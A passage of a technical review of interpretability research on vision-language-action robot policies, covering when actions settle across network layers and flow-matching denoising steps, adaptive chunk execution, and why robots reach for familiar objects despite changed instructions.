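If a policy still works without its late layers, that is poor evidence that it settled on an action before them, because it may have spare layers throughout the network. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) removed every second block from the language backbone of OpenVLA-OFT, including early ones, and the success rate was 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the full model. In π0.5, the success rate stayed close to normal when only the first and last language blocks were kept, but the same cut to the action module reduced it to 26.2%.

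Restricting what particular layers can attend to gives more direct evidence. *EWAM* (2026) describes a 30-layer policy that combines a vision-language model, a video model that predicts future camera images, and an action expert. At every layer, the positions that hold the action can attend to all three. The table shows how these positions divide their attention at different depths, and how often the robot succeeds when attention to the video model is blocked there. With nothing blocked, it succeeds 92.8% of the time.

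| Layers | Attention to vision and language | Attention to video | Attention to the action itself | Success with video masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 75.4% | 14.1% | 10.6% | 92.0% |
| 10–19 | 36.6% | 24.3% | 39.1% | 0.25% |
| 20–29 | 25.2% | 15.3% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

The shift in attention suggests that the policy interprets the scene, predicts what will happen and then refines the movement, although attention is a poor measure of dependence. Video receives about the same share of attention in the first ten layers as in the last ten, but masking it lowers performance by less than one percentage point in the first ten and by 27 points in the last ten. The late layers still use information about the future, so they do more than refine an action that is already settled.

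Masking may do some of its damage simply by removing inputs the network expects. To test whether the content of those inputs matters, the EWAM researchers recorded the predicted-future features from a successful run and inserted them into layers 10 to 19 of other runs of the same task. Across five tasks, success fell from 25 out of 25 runs to 4. In one task, the direction a bottle faces determines which arm the robot should use. All five altered runs began with the right arm, as the recorded run had, although three required the left. The choice of arm could therefore still be changed in the middle layers.

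This sequence may be specific to EWAM. In π0.5 and two other policies, the action positions attended mainly to one source at every depth. EWAM's late layers also don't have to depend on video. In a separate comparison without robot pretraining, a version whose last six layers could attend only to the action did as well as the full design.

In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenVLA, π0 and their own policy use images. They erased the image positions that showed the robot arm, the object and the area where the two meet, one layer at a time. On 1,500 recorded trajectories, erasing these positions in early layers greatly increased the action error, but doing so in the deepest layers had only a minor effect. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) found a similar pattern by swapping activations between observations.

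These results could mean that the policy has chosen an action by the deep layers. A simpler explanation is that attention has already copied the useful visual information to other positions, so erasing the original no longer matters. In that case, the choice between two objects could still be open at the positions that hold the action. Luo and colleagues also showed that late layers can use new visual information. When they trained their own policy with features from a second image encoder fed into its last 16 layers, its average success on four simulated tasks rose from 65.5% to 88%. Part of this gain may come from the extra encoder and its sharper images.

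Information about the task can also determine the action as late as the final block. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared the actions a policy produced for two wordings of the same instruction, with the same image and starting noise. In VLA-Adapter, copying the final block's features from one run to the other removed 96.8% of the difference between the actions. Copying features from a different task shifted the action towards that task. Feng and colleagues had identified the task from VLA-Adapter's first layer, so the task can still be changed long after it becomes readable. In two other policies, copying features at the best single layer removed only 10.5% and 31.3% of the difference, which suggests that the instruction's influence is spread over many layers.

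### When the target's position appears

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traced when one piece of information becomes readable. It mainly studies MolmoBot, a policy with a 36-layer vision-language model and a 36-layer action expert. Each layer of the action expert reads from the vision-language layer at the same depth, and no information flows back.

The researchers moved the robot's arm and the target object to many positions in simulated houses. They trained linear probes to recover both positions, and subtracted each house's average so that recognising the house would not help a probe. The gripper's position was readable from the first layer of both the vision-language model and the action expert. In the vision-language model, the target's position became readable between layers 12 and 21, at the words of the instruction and the last token of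 the input. In the action expert, it was readable only from layer 18.

This order makes sense because the vision-language model has to combine the instruction with the image before it can locate the right object. It also suggests that the first half of the action expert has little usable information about where to reach. But the action expert runs through all its layers at each of ten denoising steps, and by the later steps its input, the partly denoised action, already reflects the target. Layer 18 is therefore a depth within one pass, and the target may have influenced the robot's movement at an earlier step.

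Other quantities follow different patterns. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) trained a classifier to identify the robot's goal from the activations of π0.5. The classifier's accuracy rose from 56.4% at the first layer of the vision-language model to 76.4% at layer 13, then fell to 68.9% at the last layer. Accuracy hardly changed with depth in the action expert. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) reports that training a vision-language model to act made distances in the scene harder to decode from its late layers. In MolmoBot's vision-language model, the gripper command stays readable in the late layers, even though edits there stop working by layer 28. By then, the action expert has few layers left in which to read the change.

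### Has anyone looked for a late override?

To show that a policy has settled, a researcher has to compare each layer with the final action and check that every later layer stays close to it. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a final layer $L$, the commitment layer would be

$$\ell^* = \min\big\{\ell : d\big(A^{(k)}, A^{(L)}\big) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\big\}$$

A1's exit test compares only neighbouring layers, so it can miss a gradual drift. If each of ten layers moves the planned position 9 millimetres to the left, every step stays under a one-centimetre threshold, but the total change is 9 centimetres. The test can also miss a sudden reversal after two layers agree. In the chess puzzle where Leela drops a winning queen capture in its late layers, a test for agreement on the top move would have stopped before the change. The ORION figures have a similar weakness, because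 they record when a plan first comes within 2 metres but not whether it stays there.

Average squared error can hide such reversals too. Suppose a sideways command is always −1 or +1 and the late layers reverse it in one of every 100 cases. Each reversal has a squared error of 4, so the average is 0.04. A harmless error of 0.2 in every command gives the same average.

Success rates have the opposite problem, because they can hide frequent small differences between the early actions and those the full network would have produced. The robot observes the scene again after each chunk and can correct a slightly poor movement. If success stays high after an early exit, that shows only that the early actions were good enough for the task.

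No published study appears to have searched systematically for late overrides in a robot policy. Jiang and colleagues applied their action lens at every layer, but they compared different instructions at the same layer and did not track whether the action for one instruction reversed between layers. The single ORION example comes closest to a reported case, but its meaning depends on an unclear distance measure.

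In a simulator, a researcher could search properly by saving the state of the scene, decoding an action at every layer, and running each one from that same state. The most important cases would be those in which an intermediate action succeeds and the final one fails, but they would need to be compared with the opposite cases, since Leela's last layer corrects more moves than it spoils. Early-exit policies already have the necessary readouts, and the results of Izzo and colleagues suggest where to start. SmolVLA's full version was the best configuration on only 11 of the 50 Meta-World tasks. Some of the alternatives probably won by luck, with only 30 trials each, and others because they used fewer denoising steps. Any task on which a shallower action expert keeps winning in repeated trials would be a good place to look for a late override.

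## When is a continuous action settled as it is generated from noise?

In policies that generate actions from noise, an action that looks settled at a late layer can still change at the next denoising step. Denoising also starts from a random point, so if a policy can pass an obstacle on either side, that starting point may determine which side it takes.

### From noise to an action

To train a flow-matching policy, engineers take a demonstrated action chunk $a$, draw random numbers $\varepsilon$ of the same shape from a standard normal distribution, and mix the two:

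$$x_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

At time $t = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t = 1$ it is the action. All the formulas below use this convention, though many papers count in the opposite direction. As $t$ increases, the mixture moves in a straight line with velocity $a - \varepsilon$. The network receives the mixture, the time, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict that velocity by minimising squared error.

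Many pairs of noise and action pass through the same point at the same time. As *SnapFlow* (2026) explains, the network therefore learns the average velocity over all of them:

$$v(x,t) = \mathbb{E}[a - \varepsilon \mid x_t = x]$$

At run time, the policy starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves it a short distance along the predicted velocity, $x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta\, v(x_t,t)$.

At any step, one can ask where the state would end up if it kept its current velocity for all the remaining time. This is the *clean-action estimate*:

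$$\hat{a}_t = x_t + (1-t)\,v(x_t,t)$$

The action lens of Jiang and colleagues applies the velocity for only one step, whereas this estimate applies it to the end. The mixing formula shows what the estimate means. Solving it for the noise gives $\varepsilon = (x_t - t\,a)/(1-t)$, so $a - \varepsilon = (a - x_t)/(1-t)$. Averaging both sides and substituting the result for $v$ gives

$$\hat{a}_t = \mathbb{E}[a \mid x_t]$$

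A perfectly trained network's clean-action estimate is the average of the demonstrated actions that could have produced the current mixture, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Left or right of the vase

In the earlier example of a vase in the robot's path, half the demonstrators passed on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). Given the target, the state $x$ at time $t$ is normally distributed around $-t$ or $+t$, with standard deviation $1-t$. Bayes' rule gives the odds of right against left as $e^{2tx/(1-t)^2}$, and the average action is then

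$$\hat{a}_t = \tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

For $x = 0.5$, this is about 0.155 at $t = 0.2$, 0.76 at $t = 0.5$ and almost exactly 1 at $t = 0.8$. The same position becomes stronger evidence for "right" as $t$ increases, because the remaining noise is less likely to account for it.

During generation, the state moves as well. With the ideal velocity and ten equal steps, starting values of 0.5 and 0.1 give these results:

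| Time | State, starting at 0.5 | Estimate | State, starting at 0.1 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |

The starting noise determined both choices. The ideal velocity at $x = 0$ is zero at every time, so no path crosses zero, and every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1. Someone who waited for the estimate to pass 0.9 would date both choices too late, the first to $t = 0.6$ and the second to $t = 0.8$.

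The estimate lags because it averages over the training mixtures that pass through a point, rather than following the sampler's path from there. At $t = 0.2$ and $x = 0.5$, an estimate of 0.155 means that 58% of those mixtures came from a demonstration on the right. But every sampler path through that point ends on the right, because the sampler adds no further noise.

In this example, an observer could predict the outcome from the sign of one number. A real policy may start from several hundred random numbers, and the easiest way to learn which action they produce is to run the sampler to the end. That takes well under a tenth of a second on a good graphics card, so reading the choice halfway through denoising would give an overseer almost no extra warning.

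### When the starting noise does not settle it

Engineers already use the starting noise to control robots. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves a policy unchanged and trains a second one to choose its noise, which can steer the first towards a desired kind of action. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) proposes that a single fixed noise vector can outperform fresh random draws on a given task. But quite different noise vectors can produce nearly the same action, as *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) points out.

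Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the starting noise no longer determines the result. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analysed such a sampler with the same two targets, −1 and +1. Early on, the process pulls the state back towards 0 and erases random fluctuations. At a critical time, 0 becomes unstable, and the fluctuations around that time determine which target the state reaches. Later fluctuations are too weak to reverse the outcome. The critical mixture of signal and noise corresponds to about $t = 0.46$ in flow matching. The distinction matters for robots because a policy may use both kinds of sampler. *π-StepNFT* (2026), for example, describes replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one for reinforcement learning.

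An outside intervention can reverse a choice even when a deterministic sampler would otherwise fix it. In the run that starts at 0.5, subtracting 0.4 from the state once makes the arm go left if it is done at $t = 0.3$, 0.4 or 0.5, when the state is closest to 0. The same subtraction at any earlier or later step doesn't make the arm go left. As with Rana's language models, an early intervention that fails doesn't show that the choice is irreversible. Interventions during denoising also work on real policies. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) changes which motions a frozen policy favours by adding learned directions to the action expert's internal vectors at this stage.

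### Does the noise really choose between routes?

The vase example assumes that the policy has learned both routes for the same observation. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in common robot benchmarks and found hardly any. They chose moments when several actions should be equally good, such as when the robot pushes a T-shaped block from its line of symmetry, and generated many actions from different noise. The actions formed a single cluster each time.

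They then replaced the policy's random draw with the average of 64 draws. If half the draws had gone left and half right, the average would have hit the vase. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block-pushing task, from 99% to 97% in a simulated kitchen, and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations are too sparse to teach the policy a real choice between behaviours. Two demonstrators rarely do different things in almost exactly the same situation, so the policy learns to switch abruptly between behaviours as the observation changes. If so, small details of the camera image determine, before denoising begins, which side of the vase the robot will pass.

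Their results don't cover every task. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on a task where the robot must steer between six obstacles. At some points the resampled action chunks stayed close together, while at others they spread out along alternative routes. Evidently the noise can determine the route if the training data contain enough examples of each route.

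### Overall shape first, details later?

X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) proposes that the early, noisy steps matter most for a movement's overall shape and later steps mainly refine its details. The reasoning is that robot movements are smooth, so most of what matters for the task is in their broad shape.

The company applied this idea by training its policy on the error in the recovered action instead of the error in the velocity. This multiplies the usual squared error by $(1-t)^2$, which gives the noisy steps more weight. On LIBERO, the new version's success rate peaked at 96.5% after 25,000 training steps. The ordinary version was slightly ahead after 10,000 steps but never exceeded 90.3% in 35,000. The result supports the training method, but the experiment didn't record when a movement's shape appeared during generation.

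The averaging formula suggests that the hypothesis is partly right. Movement that all demonstrations share can appear at the first step, while a choice where they differ becomes visible later. For example, if every demonstrator moves forward by 1 and differs only in passing left or right, the first clean-action estimate is already 1 for the forward movement but 0 for the sideways movement, because left and right average out.

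Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, recorded the velocities of π0.5 over ten steps for six observations. The velocities changed little at first and turned more sharply near the end. This may look like a late change of plan, but a late turn has little time left to affect the action. For two successive steps, the definitions above give

$$\hat{a}_{i+1} - \hat{a}_i = (1 - t_{i+1})\,(v_{i+1} - v_i)$$

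At the last of ten steps, $1 - t$ is 0.1, so the action changes by only a tenth of the change in velocity.

Wu and colleagues used this pattern to cut generation to two steps, one covering 70% of the time and the other the remaining 30%. Simply taking two large steps can produce a badly wrong action. In the vase example, a starting value of 0.1 would end at 0.23, close to the vase. They therefore trained the second step to imitate two shorter ones, which would bring the state to +1 in the example.

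The change cut the average computing time from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds. The researchers then had a two-armed robot fold T-shirts, using two methods of joining successive action chunks. With the first method, the two-step version succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, compared with 29 for a five-step version. With the second, the two-step version succeeded in 21, compared with 23 for the ten-step version. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but both are in the direction expected if the extra steps help.

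Pan and colleagues went further with a two-step policy that uses no randomness when it runs: it predicts an average action, then refines it. The policy, built on π0, averaged 92.7% across LIBERO's four groups of tasks, compared with 92.5% for flow matching and 90.6% for a policy that predicts the action in one step. On these tasks, denoising seems to help mostly because it lets the policy correct a first attempt, and little because of random choice.

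### Using the estimate to decide when to look again

Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Tells When to Replan*, use the clean-action estimate to decide how much of each chunk to execute before taking a new observation. Their method, DVAC, measures how much the estimate of each future command $k$ still varies over the last $L$ denoising steps:

$$V(k) = \sum_{d}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{last }L}\left(\hat{a}_{i,k,d} - \bar{a}_{k,d}\right)^2$$

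Here $d$ runs over the coordinates of a command, $\bar{a}_{k,d}$ is the average estimate over those steps, and $L$ is normally 5. The robot executes commands in order until it reaches one whose variance is more than two standard deviations above the recent average, but it always executes at least one. This requires no extra training or computation of actions.

With π0.5 on LIBERO, DVAC raised the success rate from 94.75% to 98.0% and reduced the number of chunks generated per episode from 32.6 to 18.6. The baseline always executed five of the ten commands in each chunk. In a separate study, described below, π0.5 with the same fixed length succeeded 97.1% of the time, so part of the improvement may reflect a weak baseline. DVAC's gains with two other policies were under one percentage point. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the success rate rose from 35.9% to 41.6%.

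DVAC was also tested on a physical robot, with 30 trials of each of three tasks. It succeeded in 65 of the 90 trials, compared with 58 when the robot always executed 15 commands and 36 when it always executed 40. The advantage over 15 commands could easily be luck, but DVAC made about half as many calls to the policy.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAAC*, choose the chunk length by measuring how much the denoising path bends, meaning how much the velocity changes between steps relative to its average size. They calculate this for the first command, the first two, and so on, and look for where the bending grows. By the formula for successive estimates, bending and changes in the clean-action estimate are the same thing with different weights.

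In a test of what bending indicates, the policy GR00T N1.5 generated 32 chunks for each of 200 observations from LIBERO. Paths tended to bend more when the chunks differed more. Bending was greatest in the late steps, but it was less closely related to the differences between chunks there. GeoAAC therefore gives most weight to bending about a third of the way through generation. Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern in π0.5 on LIBERO, where the rank correlation was 0.54 over all ten steps and 0.79 over the first five. DVAC uses only the last five steps, though the factor $1-t$ in its estimates reduces the influence of the latest changes.

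| Test | Policy | Best fixed length tested | GeoAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | GR00T N1.5 | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| LIBERO-Pro, with objects moved | π0.5 | 30.9% | 36.2% |
| RoboCasa365, kitchen tasks | GR00T N1.5 | 66.4% | 75.1% |
| Three tasks on a physical robot | A policy built on Qwen3-VL | 53.3% | 74.4% |

For π0.5 and the physical robot, Chen and colleagues tried only one fixed length. On the physical robot, this was the full chunk of 50 commands, or one second of movement, so a shorter fixed length might have produced much of the gain. The RoboCasa365 comparison is stronger because it includes five fixed lengths.

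That comparison also shows that taking new observations more often can lower the success rate. The robot succeeded 30.1% of the time when it executed two commands before observing again, compared with 66.2% when it executed 16. One possible reason is that every new chunk starts from new noise. A robot halfway to passing the vase on the right may draw noise that sends it left, and more frequent draws give it more chances to switch.

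Some methods do not start from pure noise each time they generate actions. *VLA-Rolling* (2026) treats the unexecuted end of the previous chunk as a partly denoised action and continues from there. *REACT* (2026) spreads the denoising of each block of commands over several control cycles, with a new observation in each. The final commands depend on several recent observations, so the starting noise and the first image alone do not determine them.

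### What does an unstable estimate mean?

Both methods treat instability as a reason to look again, but it can have several causes, including missing information. When Rao and colleagues covered the left wrist camera of a working two-armed robot, the bending in the left arm's part of the action rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095, while the right arm's hardly changed. Covering the right camera reversed the pattern. They also found sharply curved paths in situations unlike π0.5's training data, such as after an unexpected collision.

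Another cause is a choice between good options. In the vase example, the estimate moves from 0 to 1 although both routes are safe and the policy has learned them perfectly. Chen and colleagues argue against relying on differences between resampled chunks because these may only reflect several valid ways to do the task. But bending has the same weakness, and their main evidence that bending measures reliability is that it correlates with those differences.

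The amount of instability also depends on the random starting noise. In the vase example, applying DVAC's formula to the last five steps gives a variance of 0.023 for the run that starts at 0.5 and 0.128 for the run that starts at 0.1. Both runs have the same observation and end at +1, but the second has more than five times the variance because it started closer to the dividing line.

The third possibility is that the robot is about to do something delicate. Feng, Cheng and colleagues had an AI model label each moment in 40 LIBERO episodes as either free movement or an operation such as grasping or placing. The variance was higher on average during operations, and DVAC executed shorter chunks then. The correlation between phase type and chunk length was only about −0.27, so phase type accounts for about 7% of the variation. GeoAAC shows a similar tendency, averaging 7.8 commands for placing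 an object and 10.5 for turning something.

Contact may make action estimates unstable even when the action doesn't need to be especially precise. According to Rao and colleagues, π0.5's paths often split near a grasp because the policy has to choose whether and when to close the gripper. If some demonstrators closed it at the fourth command and others at the sixth, the estimate for the fifth would be unstable even if both timings worked.

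Executing many resampled chunks from the same saved simulator state could distinguish these causes. If the chunks form distinct groups and all succeed, the policy has several good options. If they scatter and many fail, the policy probably lacks information. If they are nearly identical but only some succeed, the task requires more precision than the policy has.

Even a perfectly stable estimate shows only that denoising is heading consistently towards one action. Feng, Cheng and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that low variance limits the error caused by taking a few large steps instead of following the velocity continuously. The action can still be wrong. In one failure that Rao and colleagues examined, a policy was supposed to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, even though its denoising path was nearly straight. They attribute the mistake to how the vision-language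 model interpreted the instruction, which more denoising or new starting noise would be unlikely to correct.

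## Why do robots act against instructions they have encoded?

A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong object may have failed to encode the instruction, or it may have encoded the instruction correctly in its activations but acted on something else. Jiang and colleagues investigated this by changing a single noun.

### Changing one noun

Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. Each task has its own scene with six objects, one of which is the usual target. The researchers kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same but changed the instruction from "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible and within reach, and the policies had seen all the objects in training. The researchers ran a similar test on a physical robot in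 six scenes.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the named object | Finished the task with it | Went for the original object | Finished the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
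| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The arm usually completed a task that nobody had asked for.

Two earlier benchmarks had shown the same problem. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, which gives 50 new instructions for LIBERO scenes and records which object the gripper touches. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the original task in 65.6%. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) introduced 59 new instructions for LIBERO scenes, and π0.5's success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. When the new instruction changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove, π0.5 failed in all 260 trials.

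The failure is much more common on some tasks than on others. The older π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials on LIBERO-CF's spatial tasks but in 6.0% on its object tasks.

The familiar object seems to attract the arm. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the spatial scenes, three policies touched the named object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%, and their success rate doubled to 40%. Some of this improvement may have come from having a less crowded table, which could be tested by removing a different object instead.

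The policies do more than replay a memorised path, though. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) painted over the target object in the camera images with the background colour. π0.5's average success on LIBERO fell from about 87% to 10%, so it needs to see the object it reaches for.

### The words do get through

Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with nonsense like "The clock fell off the horse and landed on the pizza". On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of trials. On LIBERO-Goal, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, and the other three policies dropped to between 4% and 12%.

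All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the picture doesn't show which one to do. A robot that always did the same task would succeed about 10% of the time. These policies can evidently use an instruction when the picture doesn't identify the task.

To find out whether the network still encoded the new noun, Jiang and colleagues averaged the vectors at the instruction's word positions and trained a linear probe on these averages to identify the named object. They did this for π0.5 and GR00T, using 60 scene-object combinations in simulation and 36 on the physical robot. Accuracy on held-out combinations was essentially perfect before and after fine-tuning.

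This is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because the averaged positions include the word "milk" itself. The probe could succeed just by recognising the word, even if the policy hasn't found the milk in the picture.

A second probe, which identified the scene from the same positions, is more informative. On the physical robot, all six scenes came with the same six instructions, so the scene could not be identified from the words alone. The probe's near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that information from the picture had reached the word positions.

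### How an instruction reaches the motors

Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action. For each position $j$ in the input, they added up everything that attention carries from it to an action position across all layers, which gives a vector $e_j$. The position's share is the length of that vector divided by the total for all positions:

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert e_j\rVert}{\sum_{k}\lVert e_{k}\rVert}$$

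In π0.5, the instruction's words together accounted for 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the physical robot and 1.7% on RoboTwin. In GR00T, their share was between 12% and 23%. In one example, the instruction's target changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the gripper stayed there too.

These shares are a poor measure of influence. Giving π0.5 a random sentence cut its success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and the standard version of RoboTwin, even though the instruction's share was about fifteen times larger on LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues don't treat the attention results as evidence of a cause.

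Shi and colleagues tested the routes more directly by blocking attention between chosen groups of positions at every layer. The table shows π0.5's success over 200 episodes for each group of tasks:

| What they blocked | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Action positions attending to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Action positions attending to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
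| Images and text attending to each other beforehand | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |

Language seems to play a larger role in π0.5 than Shi and colleagues conclude. They describe its role as limited and say the policy relies mainly on vision. In LIBERO-Goal, the policy needs the instruction to choose among ten tasks, yet it succeeded 96.5% of the time when its action positions couldn't attend to any text. The instruction must have reached the action indirectly, by changing the vectors at the image positions before the action expert read them. When the researchers blocked that earlier exchange, success fell to 11.5%, about what a robot would get by always doing the same task.

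Jiang and colleagues' measurement at the word positions therefore misses much of language's influence on π0.5. Even the drop on long tasks may have little to do with the words. Across the four groups, blocking all text positions lowered performance by 13.8 points on average, but blocking only the instruction's words lowered it by 1.3. Most of the drop seems to have come from losing the markers at the start and end of the text.

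OpenVLA failed every trial when its action positions couldn't attend to text. However, the blocked text included the fixed question that OpenVLA receives with every instruction, so this result doesn't show how much the policy depends on the instruction itself. As with EWAM, blocking attention may itself also have caused some of the failures.

### Where language acts, and why small changes matter

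Wulff and Cangelosi looked inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T. They changed the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks in five ways: a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction ("right" for "left"), an object absent from the scene, and no instruction. They then patched each layer just after its attention step and measured how the error in the predicted velocity changed.

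In GR00T, the instruction acts mainly in the first third of the action module's 32 layers, where reversed directions had the largest effect, especially at layers 3, 5 and 7. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12 of 18.

The result for π0.5 is less certain because much of it relies on gradient estimates, which didn't match the results of actual patching in that model. For reversed directions, the two methods gave opposite results on whether patching raised or lowered the error.

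GR00T responded more to changed nouns than to changed verbs, and π0.5 did the opposite. Neither responded much to the name of an absent object, which in GR00T had about the same effect as a synonym. Absent nouns also caused the smallest deviations in the action lens.

Reversed directions had a large effect on GR00T's output but hardly changed its internal representations. This is possible because a network is more sensitive to some changes than to others. For a small change $\delta$ in the activations, the action changes by roughly

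$$\Delta a \approx J\,\delta$$

where $J$ contains the sensitivity of the action to each direction of change. Suppose a synonym moves the activations by 1 unit in a direction with sensitivity 0.01, while swapping "left" for "right" moves them by 0.1 units in a direction with sensitivity 5. The synonym changes the action by 0.01 and the swap changes it by 0.5, although the swap moved the activations only a tenth as far. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that "left" and "right" lie close together because they are the same kind of word and occur in similar contexts.

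Their measure of representational change may add to the contrast, because it subtracts the average before comparing the pattern of similarities among many inputs. If a new instruction shifted every input's vector by the same amount, the measure would show no change, however differently the arm moved. A monitor that only looks for large changes in activations could therefore miss an instruction with left and right exchanged.

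Wulff and Cangelosi measured every error against the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly went right after the instruction changed from "left" to "right" would have a large error, just like one that became confused. The experiment shows where language influences the action, but not whether the policy follows the new instruction.

### When the scene outweighs the sentence

Fang and colleagues describe the policy's choice as a product of two factors:

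$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\;P(l \mid a, o)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $l$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The first factor is how likely the action is in this scene without any instruction, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose training has made a reach for the ketchup 99 times as likely as a reach for the milk. If the new instruction favours the milk by 20 to 1, the odds are still about 5 to 1 for the ketchup. The word "milk" is present in the activations and makes a reach for the milk more likely, but the arm still goes to the ketchup.

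This is a way of thinking about the problem, and nobody has shown that a policy calculates such a product. But one of Fang and colleagues' experiments supports the idea that language pulls in roughly the right direction. They generated one action with the instruction and one without it, then enlarged the difference:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

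At $\omega = 1$, which gives the policy's ordinary action, π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of LIBERO-CF trials. Raising $\omega$ to 1.5 increased the rate to 40.5%, and it rose to 46.3% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied the action without the instruction. These gains suggest that the instruction was already pushing the action toward the right object, since enlarging a push in an arbitrary direction would hardly have helped the arm find it.

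The scene still had a strong influence, since the gripper touched the original object in more than half the trials. Without the extra model, even $\omega = 3$ raised OpenVLA-OFT's contact with the named object only from 4.7% to 5.8%. Language either had a very weak effect on that policy's actions or pushed them in the wrong direction.

### Is narrow training data to blame?

In many robot datasets, each scene is paired with only one task, so a policy can infer the task from the image alone. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy that learned 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark without instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version that had them.

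Jiang and colleagues found changes inside π0.5 that fit this explanation. They broke down the activations at the instruction positions into 12 components, using the same components before and after fine-tuning. They then calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene, or only the named object, could explain:

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{object}}, \qquad U_{\text{object}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{scene}}$$

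$R^2$ is the share of the variation that a model with the given labels explains. In every analysed layer from layer 2 onwards, fine-tuning increased the scene's share and reduced the object's share for all 12 components, although the object's name was still easy to decode.

This doesn't prove that the change caused the failures. A useful comparison would be a copy of π0.5 fine-tuned on several tasks per scene.

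Adding a few demonstrations of alternative tasks can help. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a physical robot with 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene, and tested it on four alternative tasks. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternative tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two.

Hou and Zhao had more mixed results. Training π0.5 on a single new instruction raised its success on that instruction from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new instructions and one original task gave 28% success on the new instructions, and adding the other 39 original tasks to the training set cut this to 4%. They trained only a small set of added weights on one graphics card, so these results are weak evidence of what large-scale training could achieve.

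The best evidence on more varied data comes from Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *HandsOn*. They trained several policies on demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks for robots with multi-fingered hands. In one task, the robot has to put a named ball in a bowl while another ball is present. The layout gives almost no clue to which ball is wanted. A classifier that saw only the layout was right 53% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer.

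The researchers swapped the ball's name and measured how far this moved the hand position that each policy predicted for one second later. They compared this with the difference between two predictions for the same, correct instruction:

| Policy | Shift after swapping the name | Difference with the same instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 14.8 cm | 7.0 cm |
| DM0.5 | 17.0 cm | 8.2 cm |
| HY-Embodied | 7.3 cm | 8.8 cm |
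| LingBot-VLA | 8.5 cm | 8.1 cm |

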